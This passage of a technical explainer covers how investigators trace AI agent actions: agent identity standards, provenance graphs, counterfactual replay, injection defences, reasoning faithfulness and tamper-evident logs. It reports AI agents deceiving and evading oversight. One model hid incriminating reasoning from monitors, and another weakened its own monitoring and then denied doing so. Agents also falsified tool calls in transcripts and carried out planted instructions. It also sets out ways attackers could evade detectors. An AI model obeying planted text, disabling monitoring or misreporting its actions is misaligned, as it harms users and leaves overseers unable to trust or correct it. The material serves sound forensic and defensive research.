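Companies began using signed requests before the standard was finished. Cloudflare, which protects websites and manages their traffic, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Visa and Mastercard have used the same foundation for payments by agents. Google signs only some requests from its agent, calls the system experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent service with one key for the whole service and plans to give individual customers their own keys.

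Most web requests still have no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. An operator can abandon one address and start again with another, and an intruder has no reason to sign its requests.

Standards for naming both user and agent are less advanced. The IETF lists the 2025 draft as no longer active, and WorkOS notes that the OAuth working group hadn't adopted it. An OAuth standard already has a field for the party acting on someone's behalf, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards don't define a consistent way to describe this relationship across different kinds of token, and proposes one. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, July 2026) proposes combining several OAuth extensions to cover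 evidence of consent and chains of delegation.

The US standards institute, NIST, is also at an early stage. In February 2026 it asked for comments on how to identify agents, audit their actions and prevent operators from later denying those actions (NIST, 2026). Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and that a demonstration project is still planned. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers a summary of the responses and invites further comments.

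Cloudflare is trying to address the problem of many users behind one agent. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that servers see an intermediary and lose sight of the user. The company has announced a coalition that will take proposals to standards bodies, but its members are unnamed, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Meanwhile, Cloudflare's customers can use a Hashed User ID to block one abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains that this ID is a coded account identifier that the company generates on its own network. The ID distinguishes accounts, but a website would still need other records to identify the person.

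### Finding the account doesn't establish intent

An identified agent can still behave badly. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) makes this point about web crawlers and announces continuing checks on whether they respect websites' preferences. Similarly, an investigator would be wrong to assume that the account holder wanted whatever the agent did. In the Medicare case, OpenAI identified itself as the source of the agent, but the agent had been assigned to research medical spending, not to hack a government server.

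The account holder may not have started the session, since someone could have stolen the key to the vendor's service. If a company offers an agent to thousands of customers through one account, the vendor's log may lead only to the company, and investigators would need the company's own records to identify the customer.

Chocron and colleagues hold that when planted text redirects an agent, the operator's account remains responsible for the session, while the outside attacker is the proximate cause of the harm. A search of the vendor's log would lead to the furniture maker whether the clerk ordered the upload or the email induced it.

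## Can logs show that an injected instruction caused an action?

Suppose the furniture maker has the complete transcript of the session in which the agent uploaded the ledger. It shows that the agent opened the supplier's email, which contained the planted line, and uploaded the file a few steps later. The order of events would be the same if the agent had ignored the line and sent the ledger for another reason, such as a note in its memory or an ambiguous phrase in the clerk's request.

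Agents often ignore planted instructions, so finding one in a log does not show that it caused the agent's action. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) tested undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the content contains planted instructions. A GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's task in 40% of the attacks, and a GPT-4o-mini agent did so in 17%. The wording of the instruction also makes a large difference. In the tests for *AttriGuard*, Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed 1.5% of the instructions that told it to ignore its previous ones, but 33% of those that posed as an important message from the user.

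Besides checking the order of events, researchers have two main ways to look for the cause of an action. They can trace each value in a tool call back to its source, or they can remove or weaken the suspect text and test whether the agent still chooses the same action. Most of the systems below are defences built to block harmful actions before they run, so the published results mostly measure how many attacks got through rather than how often a system identified the right cause.

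### Following a value back to its source

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that builds a provenance graph of each run. The nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. An edge joins two calls if the first supplied a value that the second used as an argument. Unlike a kernel-level graph, this one can separate the eleven emails, as long as each was the result of a separate call.

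Agent-Sentry treats some sources as trusted, such as the user's contact list, and others as untrusted, such as a mailbox that strangers can write to. In the invoice case, the upload has two arguments, a file name that traces back to the company drive and an outside address that traces back to the supplier's email.

The system also counts how many untrusted sources a value has passed through in a row. For an argument with a set of sources *S*:

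depth(*S*) = the largest score of any source in *S*

A source has a depth of 0 if it is the user or a trusted tool. If it is an untrusted tool, its depth is 1 plus the greatest depth among its arguments. The outside address has a depth of 1, because it came from an email that the agent found using the clerk's request. If the agent had instead taken the address from a web page linked in the email, the depth would be 2. Sequeira and colleagues regard a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker has passed the instruction through several sources to disguise it.

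Depth is one of 17 features that Agent-Sentry's statistical classifier uses to allow an action, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For an ambiguous action, Agent-Sentry compares the sensitive values with a list from earlier legitimate runs, and a language model decides any remaining cases.

The researchers tested Agent-Sentry on 5,380 stored runs of seven agents, including 2,081 successful attacks. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs. Only 3.1% of actions went to the language model for a decision, so the checks added an average of 0.073 seconds per run.

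The results were worse on tasks the researchers hadn't designed. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, the trained classifier blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Many of these tasks, such as "pay the bill", tell the agent to take everything it needs from a file, so a legitimate account number comes from the same kind of source as a planted one.

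The graph also depends on the agent reporting its sources accurately. Agent-Sentry instructs the agent to name the source of every argument, but an agent under an attacker's influence might name the wrong one. The system therefore also searches the untrusted content for the argument's value. This would catch an address that the agent attributed to the clerk but that appeared word for word in an email. It could miss a value that the agent had reworded or calculated. An investigator can run the same search on an ordinary transcript, even if nobody recorded the sources during the run.

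### Comparing the run with a clean plan

Wang, Li and Tian's AuthGraph builds two graphs. One model builds the first from the full record of the run, including any planted text, so an attacker may cause that graph to show the wrong reason for the agent's actions. A second model receives only the user's request and the list of available tools. It builds the other graph, a plan that lists the expected tool calls and the permitted source of each important argument. AuthGraph then compares the run with the plan.

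In the AuthGraph paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has planted a fake flight code, EVIL-123, in a hotel listing. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search. AuthGraph looks for EVIL-123 in the original text of the flight results, doesn't find it and flags the booking. It searches the original text because the first model's summary might repeat the attacker's false information.

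With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AuthGraph reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and task completion from 53% to 51%. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, task completion on AgentDyn fell further, from 50% to 37%. AuthGraph also made the average AgentDojo task take 1.87 times as long and use 4.23 times as many tokens.

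The plan isn't always isolated from outside content. If a task depends on what the agent finds, as in "reply to urgent emails", the planning model reads some of that content and extends the plan. It can add only tools from a list it approved earlier, but an attacker might misuse one of those. AuthGraph would also accept a false flight code if the attacker had changed the flight database, because the code would come from the expected source.

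A plan for summarising invoices would include searching the mailbox and opening emails, but not uploading a file, so AuthGraph would probably flag the ledger upload. The flag would show that the upload went beyond the clerk's request, but an error by the agent could produce the same mismatch, so the investigator would still need to connect the upload to the planted line.

ProvenanceGuard, presented in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026), looks for errors of that kind. It is designed for agents that misunderstand a request, such as one that sends Daniel money when the user asked it to request $30 from him. The paper excludes prompt injection. ProvenanceGuard checks whether the tool suits the task and whether the context supports the argument values. It then asks a language model, without showing it the proposed action, whether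 the request allows more than one reasonable action. If it does, the agent should have asked the user.

On average across eleven models, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of 148 faulty runs on one benchmark and 18.7% of 62 on another. A single prompt asking a model to judge the action missed 44.3% and 32.4%, respectively. ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0% of 326 runs that were completing their tasks correctly, while the single prompt interrupted 31.2%.

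ProvenanceGuard could give a misleading answer for the ledger. It accepts earlier tool results as evidence for an argument, and the outside address appears in one of them. It also takes the agent's own description of the current subtask as given, so if the agent had adopted "reconcile the ledger" as a subtask, an upload to that address might seem well supported.

### Instructions that supply no argument

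The arguments of an injected action can all come from trusted sources, although Sequeira and colleagues state that at least one always comes from an untrusted source. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to check the invoices against ledger.xlsx, and the planted line is an instruction for any assistant to delete the ledger when it has finished. The agent then calls the delete tool with the file name "ledger.xlsx". The file name came from the clerk, so the graph links the deletion to the clerk's request and not to the email that prompted it.

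Tracing data flow fails here because the email affected which tool the agent chose but supplied none of the tool's arguments. Planted text can also change the order of tool calls. It can even persuade an agent to leave something out, such as a warning about a duplicate invoice, and an omission leaves no tool call to trace.

Both defences have other checks that might catch the deletion. Agent-Sentry considers which tools the agent has already used, and AuthGraph looks for calls to tools that are not in the plan. When Wang, Li and Tian removed AuthGraph's tool check, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1% to 21%. It rose to 18% when they removed the check on argument sources instead. The tool checks can show that the deletion was unexpected, but not which text prompted it.

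Adding an edge for every possible influence wouldn't help, because the model reads its whole prompt each time it chooses an action, so all eleven emails would have an edge to every later call. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports an action from events that influenced it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. An investigator has to change the emails and observe the result to find out which of them mattered.

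### Replaying a run with one step changed

Counterfactual replay applies the "but-for" test to an agent by running it again with one input changed or removed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes how to do this with a stored run. The investigator changes one step and lets the agent continue from there with the same model and settings. Because the model's output is partly random, the investigator repeats this many times and compares how often each outcome occurs with and without the change.

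*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, expresses the comparison as a formula:

Δ*U*(*e*) = *U*(original run) − *U*(run with event *e* removed)

*U* is a score for the outcome. In the invoice case, it could be 1 if the ledger leaves the firm and 0 if it doesn't, so the average difference would be the difference between two rates.

An investigator has reason to doubt a language model's judgment of which step in a transcript was decisive. Shah reports that the best models named the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. The agent often decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out.

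Some outcomes depend on two steps together. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method adds the steps in different orders, measures how much each addition changes the outcome, and averages the results. If the upload happened only when the agent had both read the planted line and found the ledger, each step would get half the credit.

Shah tested the procedure on artificial models with known causes. In one model, two steps acted together and a third did nothing. The procedure gave them credits of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, for a total of 0.909, compared with the correct total of 0.91. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but it doesn't show how often the procedure would find the right cause in a real agent's run.

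### Testing an action before it runs

AttriGuard performs a small replay before each tool call. A language model first rewrites the outside content to weaken its commands, rather than deleting it, because the agent may need facts from it. For example, it turns a direct order to send a report into a description of that order. AttriGuard then queries the agent's model again with the rewritten content and the original record of the agent's earlier actions. Keeping those actions fixed prevents small, harmless differences from building up between the original run and the replay.

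If the second query produces the same call, AttriGuard lets it run. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another language model checks whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks the call if the second query doesn't use that tool.

In tests with four models, none of 882 attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard. With the defence added, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% for Llama 3.3. The average run took about three times as long.

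Attackers who knew how AttriGuard worked did better. An automated attacker could revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of the cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama, even though AttriGuard used a stricter rewriting setting than in the main test.

CausalArmor avoids generating the action again. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, calculate how much each part of the prompt contributed to an action the agent has already proposed. For part *X* of context *C* and proposed action *Y*, the score is:

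Δ*X*(*Y*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)

P is the probability that a model would produce *Y*. A high score means that removing *X* makes the action much less likely. CausalArmor divides each score by the length of *Y* and, by default, flags any piece of untrusted content that scores higher than the user's request. It then removes suspected instructions from the flagged text and lets the agent choose again.

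Suppose the ledger upload followed a mailbox search, eleven opened emails and one opened file, each with its own result. CausalArmor would score the upload with the full prompt, without the clerk's request, and without each of the 13 results in turn. It can process these 15 versions as one batch. Commercial models often don't provide the probabilities needed for these scores, so Kim and colleagues used a smaller open model to calculate them.

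On AgentDojo's 629 injection tasks, CausalArmor reduced successful attacks to nearly zero. A harder test used 115 online shopping tasks and an attacker that could read the conversation and adapt to it. There, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.65%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 73.6% to 71.0% and made them take 1.38 times as long. An attacker could try to evade CausalArmor by spreading an instruction over several emails so that no single email scored highly.

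Kim and colleagues also found that removing the planted text didn't always stop the attack, because the agent may already have repeated the instruction in its own reasoning. The average attack success rate was 1.75% when they left that reasoning in the prompt and 0.29% when they hid it. An investigator who replays a stored prompt without the planted line should also remove anything the agent wrote after reading it, or the replay may understate the line's effect.

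### A worked example with the ledger

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator rebuilds the furniture maker's agent in an isolated environment with simulated tools, so no real file leaves the firm. Each replay starts just before the agent opens the supplier's email. In half of the replays, the investigator replaces the planted line with a harmless sentence of similar length. The rest of the email stays the same, because removing the invoice as well would change what the replays test.

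| Version of the email | Replays | Ledger sent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planted line | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| Without the planted line | 50 | 1 | 2% |

Difference = 41/50 − 1/50 = 0.82 − 0.02 = 0.80

The planted line raised the chance of an upload by an estimated 80 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary if the investigator repeated the experiment, is:

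√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 50 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.058

A simple 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 69 to 91 points. This formula works poorly when a count is as low as 1. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable for small counts, gives about 65 to 88 points. The effect is large by either method.

The interval covers only random variation between replays, not mistakes in rebuilding the agent, such as using the wrong model or leaving out a memory file. The replays also don't rule out other but-for causes, such as the clerk's request.

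### From the agent's tendency to the actual upload

The 80-point difference describes what this agent tends to do under these conditions. The real upload happened once, and nobody can rerun it with the same random choices but without the line. The agent did not send the ledger in 9 of the 50 replays with the line and sent it in 1 of the 50 without the line, so neither outcome was certain.

The rates still put a limit on how often the line made no difference. Out of 100 runs with the line, about 82 would end in an upload. About 2 of those 100 would have ended in one without the line too. So at least 80 of the 82 uploads, or 98%, depended on the line:

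(0.82 − 0.02) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.98

The rate without the line is uncertain because it comes from a single upload. If the true rate were 10%, near the highest rate consistent with 1 in 50, the share would be at least 88%.

This is a strong result, but it applies only to uploads made under the replay's conditions, so the investigator has to argue that the actual upload was made under them too. In the transcript, a mention of "reconciliation" just before the upload would strengthen that argument, and a different stated reason for sending the file would weaken it.

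### Replaying an old run

The argument is weaker if the agent's surroundings have changed since the incident. The vendor may also have replaced or withdrawn the model. Even under the same model name, identical replays can differ. AttriGuard reports occasional differences despite using settings that minimise randomness, and attributes them mainly to vendors sending requests to different versions or machines.

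Using another model changes what the replay measures. AgentDojo attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-4o as against GPT-4o-mini, so one model's upload rate is weak evidence of the other's. The relative influence of different pieces of text may vary less between models. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence scores had a correlation of 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. In their own tests, open models with more than 12 billion parameters were nearly as good at detecting attacks as the full-size model would have been. A substitute model could therefore help an investigator choose which emails to examine, but it couldn't establish the original agent's upload rate.

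For the replay, the investigator needs the agent's memory as it was before the email arrived. If the agent wrote a note about the upload afterwards, a replay with the current memory files would include that note in both versions. The agent might then send the ledger even without the planted line, which would make the line seem less important. A transcript that omits part of the original prompt causes similar uncertainty.

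Websites and mailboxes also change, so the investigator should supply the recorded tool results instead of fetching new ones. This works until the replayed agent makes a call that the original agent didn't make, because that call has no recorded result. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes another replay method, which runs the remaining steps where possible and otherwise uses a language model to predict what would have happened. A predicted result is weaker evidence because it depends on that model's guess.

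*ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, cites evidence that complete records and reproducible environments improve attribution. The investigator can test the reconstruction by first replaying the run unchanged. If the ledger leaves the firm in only 1 of 50 of these replays, either the reconstruction lacks something important or the original upload was unusual. In both cases, the replays would be poor evidence of what caused the upload.

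### Influence without wrongdoing

Suppose the clerk had asked the agent to pay the supplier's invoice, and the email contained the correct account number. Removing the email would stop the payment, so a replay would show that the email had a large effect. But the clerk authorised the payment, and the agent needed the email to make it.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) make this objection to systems such as CausalArmor and AttriGuard in *Influence Is Not Authority*. They built 24 cases and compared two versions in which the user's permission and the agent's action were the same. A required value, such as an account number, came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other. They also tested a version in which the agent took an unauthorised action, such as sending money to someone else.

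The researchers didn't have CausalArmor's code, so they rebuilt its score from the published description and calculated it with Llama and Gemma. A lower score made an action look more like an attack. Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases with both models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than making the action unauthorised did.

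Unauthorised actions still scored lower on average than authorised ones that used the same tool, by 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma, but no threshold separated the two groups well. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

AttriGuard had a related problem. In 240 trials of each type, it blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It automatically passed any action that exactly matched the second query's call, which let through 57.5% of the unauthorised actions but only 29.2% of the authorised ones. The final review blocked a larger share of the unauthorised actions it received, but fewer of them reached it.

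Defenders of these systems can reply that the 24 cases were artificial and that the researchers fixed the proposed actions in advance. They can also point out that AttriGuard reduced harm when agents ran 14 tasks from start to finish. When the text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. AttriGuard prevented fewer authorised outcomes when the text conflicted with the request than when it did not, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

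AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to keep facts and weaken only commands, so the account number and the payment should both survive. In principle this answers the objection, although the 47.1% figure suggests that it often fails in practice. A defender could also add a separate check of authority. For example, AuthGraph's plan could allow the account number to come from the email but require the recipient to come from the clerk.

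A replay can provide evidence that the planted line influenced the agent, but not that the line's author had any authority to instruct it. To judge that, the investigator has to check what the clerk asked for and which sources the operator's rules allowed the agent to follow.

### Which methods work after the event?

These methods can block an action only during the run, but an investigator can repeat much of the analysis later if the right records survive.

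| Method | Use after the event | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | Yes; the researchers tested it on stored runs | The source of each argument, as the agent reported it during the run |
| AuthGraph | Possible in principle | The full transcript, the user's request and the list of tools |
| ProvenanceGuard | Yes; the researchers tested it on stored runs | The transcript, tool descriptions and the agent's plan, which another model can infer |
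| CausalArmor | The scoring is possible in principle | The full prompt, with each source marked, and a model that reveals probabilities |
| AttriGuard | Designed for use during the run; later use amounts to a new replay | The original model and the full prompt at each step |
| Causal Agent Replay | Yes, by running the agent again | The original model and settings, and tools that can safely run again |

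An operator that wants to replay a run should therefore save the full prompt for each model call, the exact model version and settings, every tool result, and dated copies of the agent's memory files.

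## How far can the records and their interpretation be trusted?

The replays of the ledger upload began from a transcript, and both the transcript and an investigator's reading of it can be wrong. The agent may have given a false reason for the upload. Its software may have left out a tool call or recorded a result that the tool never returned. A person or language model reading the log may see a connection that the log doesn't contain.

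### Does reasoning text give the real cause?

An agent's reasoning text may omit what influenced its actions. Researchers test for such omissions by giving a model a hint, checking whether the hint changed the answer, and then looking for the hint in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

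In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and from 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer to 79.4% for an answer key obtained without permission.

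These rates depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with Sonnet 4 as the judge, but 98.9% with a method that searched for key phrases before consulting other judges. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. An investigator therefore can't take a rate from one of these studies and apply it to a different agent.

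An agent's reasoning can reveal influences that its final answer omits. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Someone who sees only the agent's summary is much less likely to learn what influenced the agent, and vendors that return only summaries of the reasoning may remove some of the evidence.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the invoice case, where the planted text arrived in a tool result. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions that invite an opinion, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with material, such as emails or personal notes, that revealed the user's leanings. The researchers placed the same text either in the user's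 message or in a tool result.

The researchers took the answers that followed the user's preference and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to name the source of everything they relied on did not reliably help. For seven models, this instruction narrowed the gap between the two sources in how often the model silently followed the preference, but for four it widened that gap. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models had become less open about preferences in the user's message.

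The figures may differ for injected instructions, because the study tested a preference rather than a command and the researchers wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves. The result is still a problem for investigators, because planted text nearly always reaches an agent through a tool.

Reasoning text is a better guide to what an agent decided than to why. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied models playing Texas Hold'em poker. When the models marked their decision with an explicit tag, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a different move in 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. A cruder program that guessed Haiku's decision from its free text reported a mismatch in 26.4% of cases, because it often mistook moves the model had only considered for its decision. Someone skimming a transcript to find where an agent decided to send a ledger could make the same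 mistake.

The link between Haiku's reasons and its decisions was weaker. In a separate run, Haiku had to write down its chance of winning, the chance it needed for a bet to pay off, and the rule for comparing the two. In one hand it estimated a 42% chance when it needed 16.7%, and restated a rule under which it should raise, but then called, saying its hand was marginal. About a third of the errors that Wang could classify were of this kind, and in 99.5% of those Haiku acted more cautiously than its own rule prescribed. The test checks only whether an explanation is consistent, and a consistent explanation can still leave out the real cause.

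Newer models may leave investigators less evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Agents can also make false statements to their users. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had weakened its own monitoring and then denied it.

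None of this makes the text worthless, but a mention of the planted line and a failure to mention it deserve different weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents which upload a ledger because of a planted line mention the line 40% of the time, while agents which upload it for other reasons mention the line 5% of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, the probability that the line was the cause becomes:

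After a mention: 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%

After no mention: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%

A mention would be fairly strong evidence here. Silence would barely move the investigator from 50%.

### What a hash chain proves

If the agent's account is doubtful, the record of its actions has to carry more of the case, and someone may have altered that record. A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different value. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

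*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 81 of the furniture maker's log from "upload ledger.xlsx" to "open ledger.xlsx", the stored hash no longer matches the entry, and recomputing that hash breaks the link to entry 82. A person who controls the whole file could also recompute every later hash. The operator can guard against this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an independent party, or by having the log signed with a private key that the person doesn't hold.

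*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs by four levels of protection: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had records with tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

Even the strongest level proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the software sealed them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, claims only to prove that a record exists and is intact. The hashes don't show who wrote an entry, whether anyone authorised the action or whether the entry was true. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in dozens of transcripts, and a hash chain over those transcripts would have preserved the false output.

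It also can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder designed to detect any later change, deletion or reordering, but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that no such guarantee is possible from the agent's side alone. If the agent uploaded the ledger and left the call out of its log, the signed entries would be the same as if it had uploaded nothing. The log would pass every check in either case, so no one could tell from it whether the upload happened.

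In an experiment cited in the same paper, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an agent's record. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

As a result, it is easier to show from an agent's log that the agent exceeded its permissions than that it stayed within them. One authentic entry can show a violation if the investigator has a complete list of the permissions. A log with no violations doesn't show that the agent complied unless there is also an independent record in which any violation would have appeared. For the furniture maker, that might be the log of a gateway that every outgoing request has to pass through.

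### A recorder outside the agent

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design built around this problem. It assumes that an outsider may plant instructions, that an agent may behave differently because it expects an investigation, and that part of the logging system may leave out entries or add false ones. The recorder therefore runs outside the agents and takes no instructions from the content it records. It sits at five points that an agent can't avoid when it acts: calling the model, calling a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task.

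At each point the recorder numbers its entries and links them in a hash chain. If the log of tool calls goes from 80 to 82, the gap shows that an entry is missing, which an ordinary hash chain might not. This works only for channels the recorder monitors. If the agent uploads data over an internet route that nobody listed, the upload leaves no gap in the numbers.

The recorder also labels each piece of text with its source as it enters the model's prompt, and the agent can't change the label later. In the invoice case, the supplier's message would carry a label such as "email, untrusted" wherever it appeared in the prompt. An agent may still obey text labeled untrusted, but the investigator can use the labels to decide which passages to remove in a replay. The recorder also saves the agent's reasoning, but only as something the agent wrote, and HANSARD's causal graph has no edge from a stated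 reason to an action.

A company that controls its own recorder could still falsify everything in it. HANSARD proposes that each organisation involved, such as the operator, the model vendor and the tool provider, continuously publish hashes of its log. To go undetected, a false entry would then have to agree with records that somebody else holds. The hashes are small enough to keep for years after the organisation has deleted the log's contents, so someone who kept a copy of a transcript could still show that it matches the original.

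### When two planted texts each suffice

Suppose that two of the eleven emails, from different senders, each contain a line telling the agent to upload the ledger to the same address. The agent uploads it once, and either line would have been enough. An investigator who removes one line and replays the run still sees the upload, because the other line is there. Tested one at a time, both lines appear harmless. The investigator has to test them together as well, as in these invented results:

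| Planted lines left in | Replays | Ledger sent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| B only | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| A only | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Neither | 50 | 1 | 2% |

The investigator needs many replays of each version, since Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found that two runs of a reasoning agent on the same attack can disagree up to 35% of the time. The effect *v* of a set of lines is the upload rate with everything in place minus the rate with that set removed:

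*v*(A) = 0.98 − 0.98 = 0

*v*(B) = 0.98 − 0.98 = 0

*v*(A and B) = 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

HANSARD compares the joint effect with the separate ones in a number called the synergy residual. Sardianos and colleagues define it for groups of agents, but the arithmetic is the same for emails:

*ρ* = [*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B)] ÷ *v*(A and B) = (0.96 − 0 − 0) ÷ 0.96 = 1

A value near 1 means the set caused the harm, but removing any one member would not have prevented it. If the agent had needed both lines, perhaps because one gave the address and the other named the file, removing either would have stopped the upload. Each line would then have an effect of 0.96, and *ρ* would be (0.96 − 1.92) ÷ 0.96 = −1. HANSARD divides responsibility using Shapley values, which here give each line half of the joint effect, or 0.48.

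Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Eleven emails have 2,048 possible combinations, and 50 replays of each would take 102,400 runs. Cleaning all eleven emails and then restoring them one at a time takes only 12 versions and 600 runs. This finds every line that is sufficient by itself but misses lines that work only in combination. HANSARD has the investigator declare a limit on the search in advance, and a negative result means only that there was no cause within that limit.

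A backup can hide a cause in a different way. Suppose one subagent uploads the ledger, and another would have uploaded it if the first hadn't. Without the first in the replay, the second uploads the ledger instead. HANSARD therefore repeats the replay with the second subagent kept inactive, as it was in the real run. If the ledger is not uploaded this time, the first subagent counts as a cause. This test follows Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, which lets an investigator hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. It can't separate the two emails, because both planted lines were present in the real run, so the joint test is necessary there.

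Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause, which they call "attribution laundering". This would push the separate effects towards zero and *ρ* towards 1, so the attempt would leave a sign. But an honest operator's spare agents would leave the same sign, because they are there to replace one another.

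### Matching the claim to the evidence

HANSARD also limits what an investigator may claim from each kind of evidence. The last column applies its four tiers to the ledger.

| Tier | Evidence | Permitted claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account that fits the log | A hypothesis | The email may have prompted the upload |
| E1 | A sealed log, with proof that no entry is missing from the recorded channels | What the recorder captured | The agent opened the email and then sent the file |
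| E2 | E1 plus replays, with their margin of error and the extent of the search | A cause | The planted lines caused the upload |
| E3 | E2 plus independent recorders in other organisations | A responsible person or organisation | The agent was acting for the furniture maker |

The highest tier a finding can reach depends on what the operator installed before the incident. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0, however careful the later work. A replay that started from an ordinary transcript would therefore support only a hypothesis, even if it showed an effect of 80 percentage points.

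This is a sensible warning, but it is too strict as a measure of what investigators can know. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes a recorder of this kind, so the identification of OpenAI's agents would probably stay at E0 as well. Yet few people would call the identification a mere hypothesis, because the two companies had matched their evidence and OpenAI had the transcripts of the attack.

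Nobody has tested HANSARD. Sardianos and colleagues describe it as an architecture, not a system, and report no experiments. They don't know how much the recorder would slow a busy service or how *ρ* behaves when some agents are interchangeable and others aren't. They think the largest gap is establishing when a replay is valid, and they recommend making no causal claim if the vendor may have silently changed a hosted model.

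### Language models as analysts

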